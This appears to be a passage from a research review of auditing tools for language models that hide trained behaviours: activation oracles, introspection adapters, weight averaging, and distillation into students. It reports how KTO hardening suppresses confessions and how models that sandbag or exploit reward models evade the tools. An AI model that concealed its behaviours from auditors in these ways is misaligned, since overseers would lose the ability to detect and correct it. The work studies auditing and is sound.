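Linear probes trained on the oracles' internal activations predicted which of the five words the secret-keeper was hiding. At layer 33 of 36, the probes were right about 93% of the time on hints for all five specially trained oracles, compared with 94% for the base oracle and 20% for guessing. However, the activations were averaged over the tokens of the oracle's own answer, so a probe could be right even when the oracle was wrong. For example, if an oracle always answered "tree" for the "leaf" model, a probe could learn that "tree" means "leaf".

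The results for earlier layers suggest that something like this happened. The secret-keeper's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, but the probes were already right about 98% of the time at layer 4. At that layer, the oracle's only information about the secret-keeper comes from the text of its own answer and the length of its prompt, which contains one placeholder for each activation. The score at layer 33 is therefore no evidence that the oracle holds the word anywhere except in what it writes.

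Logit-lens readings from layer 33 are more useful. On hints from cooperative models, the base oracle ranks the right word between first and third. The own-word oracles rank it between 97th and 267th for four words, and 8,788th for "leaf". These ranks are poor for reading off the answer, but on off-topic questions the same oracles rank the same words between about 8,000th and 100,000th. The hints still move each oracle towards its own word, although the cause may be the subject of the clue.

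An oracle is a standard model plus an adapter. In a final, causal test, Bersia and Gaintseva removed the adapter from six layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the own word's average probability from 0.23 to 0.47, about halfway back to the base oracle's average of 0.67. Removing it from the first six layers, or from every layer, left the oracle unable to answer.

This is good evidence that much of the loss is in the oracle, though the averages cover only 20 replies for each of the five words, all hints from cooperative models. The researchers didn't check whether the same removal helped with other words, so the removal may have partly reversed the general loss. Removing the adapter from layers 12 to 17 worked almost as well, with an average of 0.42. Those layers run before the activations enter, so the adapter there can't be suppressing a word the oracle has already recognised.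 It must affect how the oracle processes the question or the placeholders. An oracle that no longer searches for "moon" would fit this result better than one that finds the word but doesn't report it.

### Adapters that make a model describe itself

Another kind of reader uses the concealing model directly. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found, for example, that models trained to make risky economic choices could sometimes describe themselves as risk-seeking, although their training data contained no such description. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such reports reliable by adding a small set of weights, called an introspection adapter, that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned to do. The adapter changes the suspect model so that it discloses more. It takes in no separate activations, so it isn't a reader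 in the strict sense.

Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one shared adapter $A$ across all of them by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(A)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y)}\big[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the frozen adapter that carries behaviour $i$, and $\oplus$ means adding an adapter's weights. $x$ is a question to the model about any unusual tendencies, and $y$ is the true description. A second stage used direct preference optimisation to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

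On AuditBench, whose models hide 14 behaviours under supervised or KTO hardening, an auditing agent with the adapter identified 59% of behaviours. The next-best tool scored 53% and the best activation-based one 44%. The lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for text completion on the corrected AuditBench models. Shenoy and colleagues break the results down by type of hardening only in charts, without exact figures.

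They also ran a test that closely resembles the own-word oracle. Normally the suspect's behaviour is new to the adapter, which was trained on models without it. For two AuditBench behaviours, the researchers instead started with a model that already had the behaviour, gave copies of it other behaviours, and trained the adapter to report only those. The adapter then reported the original behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was new. As with the oracles, the trained tool was less likely to report something that had been present throughout training but was never part of the right answer. An adapter built from an assistant that was concealing something would have this handicap from the start.

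The adapter partly overcame hardening in the replication of Marks and colleagues' model, which exploits fictional flaws in reward models. Over 100 questions, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the objective that connects them.

False reports are the method's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's training set and were not its own. They also tested two models from a UK government study that underperform on purpose. With the adapter, these models reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers, but AuditBench models that don't underperform did so in 15.8%. The details were usually wrong. For example, one model reported needing a password to answer correctly, a condition copied from the training set.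 The researchers had no harmless 70-billion-parameter models to use as a control.

On Qwen3-14B, an adapter of rank one, the smallest possible, applied at a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the model already contains the information and needs only a small change to report it. In one example, a model trained to add safety warnings was asked about itself, and words for hazards and protective gear appeared in its middle layers. They faded before the output unless the adapter was applied. Late suppression would produce this pattern, but that model had not been trained against confession. The fading may be what normally happens to a relevant idea that the model has no reason to mention.

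### What the adapters recover under each kind of hardening

*WaXup* improves the training of these adapters and gives the missing breakdown. An adapter trained on only 520 example models soon memorises them. The researchers therefore averaged the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models to make new models with some of both behaviours, and trained the adapter to describe the combination.

They tested adapters on Qwen3-14B versions of the AuditBench models, counting the share of 50 answers that correctly identified the behaviour. Averaging raised this share by 4.7 percentage points overall. The study gives the gain for each kind of model in both absolute and relative terms, which implies roughly these percentages:

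| How the model learned its behaviour | Hardening | Ordinary adapter | Adapter with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Supervised | 18 | 23 |
| Transcripts | KTO | 17 | 24 |
| Documents | Supervised | 19 | 23 |
| Documents | KTO | 8 | 9 |

These scores count only correct reports, so they don't show whether false ones also became more common.

KTO makes little difference to the score for models that learned from transcripts, but more than halves it for models that learned from documents. An ordinary adapter worked hardly better than no adapter on the models that learned from documents. *WaXup* suggests that these models are too different from the ones the adapter was trained on.

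If KTO had merely erased the descriptions that the document-trained models had read, those models should score about 17% to 24%, like the transcript-trained models, rather than 8%. So KTO may have done something more to them, such as teaching them a concealment that survives the adapter or disrupting how they process questions about themselves. Using an adapter can't separate these possibilities, because it adds to the same weights that the hardening changed.

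### Students of hardened models

Prasanna and colleagues tried to get around concealment by questioning a different model. They had the document-trained AuditBench models answer everyday requests, then trained a student, the original Llama 3.3 70B, to imitate the answers. At each position, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave its 20 most likely tokens. The student should reveal the hidden behaviour when questioned if it learns that behaviour faster than it learns to conceal it.

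Under a system prompt that demanded honesty about a hidden goal, teachers with supervised hardening confessed 22% of the time and their students 65%. The students' figure is the best of 35 checkpoints saved during training, but giving the teachers the same 35 chances would raise their rate only to about 26%. Teachers with KTO hardening confessed 0.3% of the time, and their students 7%.

Even the 7% may be too high. The student of a harmless teacher still appeared to confess to seeking an emotional bond with users 16.5% of the time, because models pressed to name a goal often invent one about keeping users engaged. Seeking an emotional bond was also the behaviour that contributed most to the KTO students' average, at 38%.

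The students of supervised models learned about the behaviours mostly from faint statistical traces in the answers. One teacher becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Single answers can't show this, but its student described the escalation and confessed more than 80% of the time. In a separate run without the detailed probabilities, removing every answer that displayed the behaviour didn't significantly reduce confessions. The traces seem to be readable mainly by a student with the same starting weights, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B confessed only 18% of the time after training on the same data.

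A student of this kind is an indirect reader. It hasn't been trained against confessing at the start, so any tendency not to confess must come from the teacher's answers. The KTO students' failure to confess is therefore informative, though it has more than one possible cause.

### Better hidden, or less known to the model

Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the KTO models stay silent either because they conceal more strongly or because they have less access to their own behaviour. Either explanation could also account for the students' silence. The students might pick up a habit of concealment faster than they pick up knowledge of the behaviour, or a teacher with little access to its own behaviour might pass on the behaviour without the knowledge.

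Prasanna and colleagues favour less access as the explanation, mainly because the natural language autoencoder named the behaviour far less often in KTO models than in supervised ones. The autoencoder was a published one made for the ordinary Llama model, so a learned blind spot can't explain this gap. Across the 14 behaviours, students also confessed more when the autoencoder had found the behaviour more readily in their supervised teachers (correlations of 0.60 to 0.89, depending on the system prompt). The researchers suggest that a teacher has to be "thinking" about its behaviour, in some sense, for the knowledge to pass through unrelated answers. When they tried to pass on a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a trigger) using answers in which the trigger never occurred, the student didn't acquire it.

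The KTO models show their behaviours on everyday requests more often than the supervised ones, which also supports this explanation. Among the supervised teachers, those that displayed their behaviour more tended to have students that confessed more, so the KTO students should have confessed more too. They apparently picked up the behaviour without its description.

One result is weak evidence against the proposed mechanism. When Prasanna and colleagues told the supervised teachers to think about their goals while answering, confessions did not clearly increase, and they tended to decrease under the most direct system prompt.

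The best evidence for stronger concealment is that some students confessed more and more during training and then began to confess less. Prasanna and colleagues interpret this as the students learning the behaviour first and the concealment later. The decline largely disappeared when the teachers had never been trained against confession. The few KTO students that confessed at all showed the same rise and fall, so they may have picked up a habit of concealment too. But the students might equally have been picking up the teachers' lack of access or their garbled style. The researchers say they can't rule out that concealment accounts for part of the gap.

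The explanations predict different results for an independent reader, one built from the original model. If KTO taught the models to hide a description they still form, the reader should find it somewhere before the point of suppression, and searching more layers and tokens should help. The activations might also contain signs of hiding, like the words "secret" and "hint" that Blasi Núñez and colleagues found in secret-word models. If the models have lost access, no search of their chat activations will find the description. The reader might still detect the topic while the behaviour is happening, such as animals when the animal-welfare model brings up a restaurant's ingredients, but it wouldn't find a statement that the model always does this.

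The low autoencoder score fits the second prediction better, but it was measured right after an opening designed to force a confession. If the models stop recalling their behaviour whenever they detect such an attack, they would be concealing it and would also lose access to it until the attack ended. An independent reader would then find the description on harmless questions about the assistant but not on hostile ones.

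Testing the students could distinguish between the explanations without relying on the hardened teachers' activations. The students are versions of the same Llama model, so the published autoencoder should work on them, and the researchers saved checkpoints throughout training. If a KTO student has learned both the behaviour and to hide it, the autoencoder should sometimes reveal the behaviour even when the student won't confess, perhaps most clearly around the peak in confessions. If the teacher had no description to pass on, the autoencoder should reveal nothing at any checkpoint, even in students that clearly show the behaviour.
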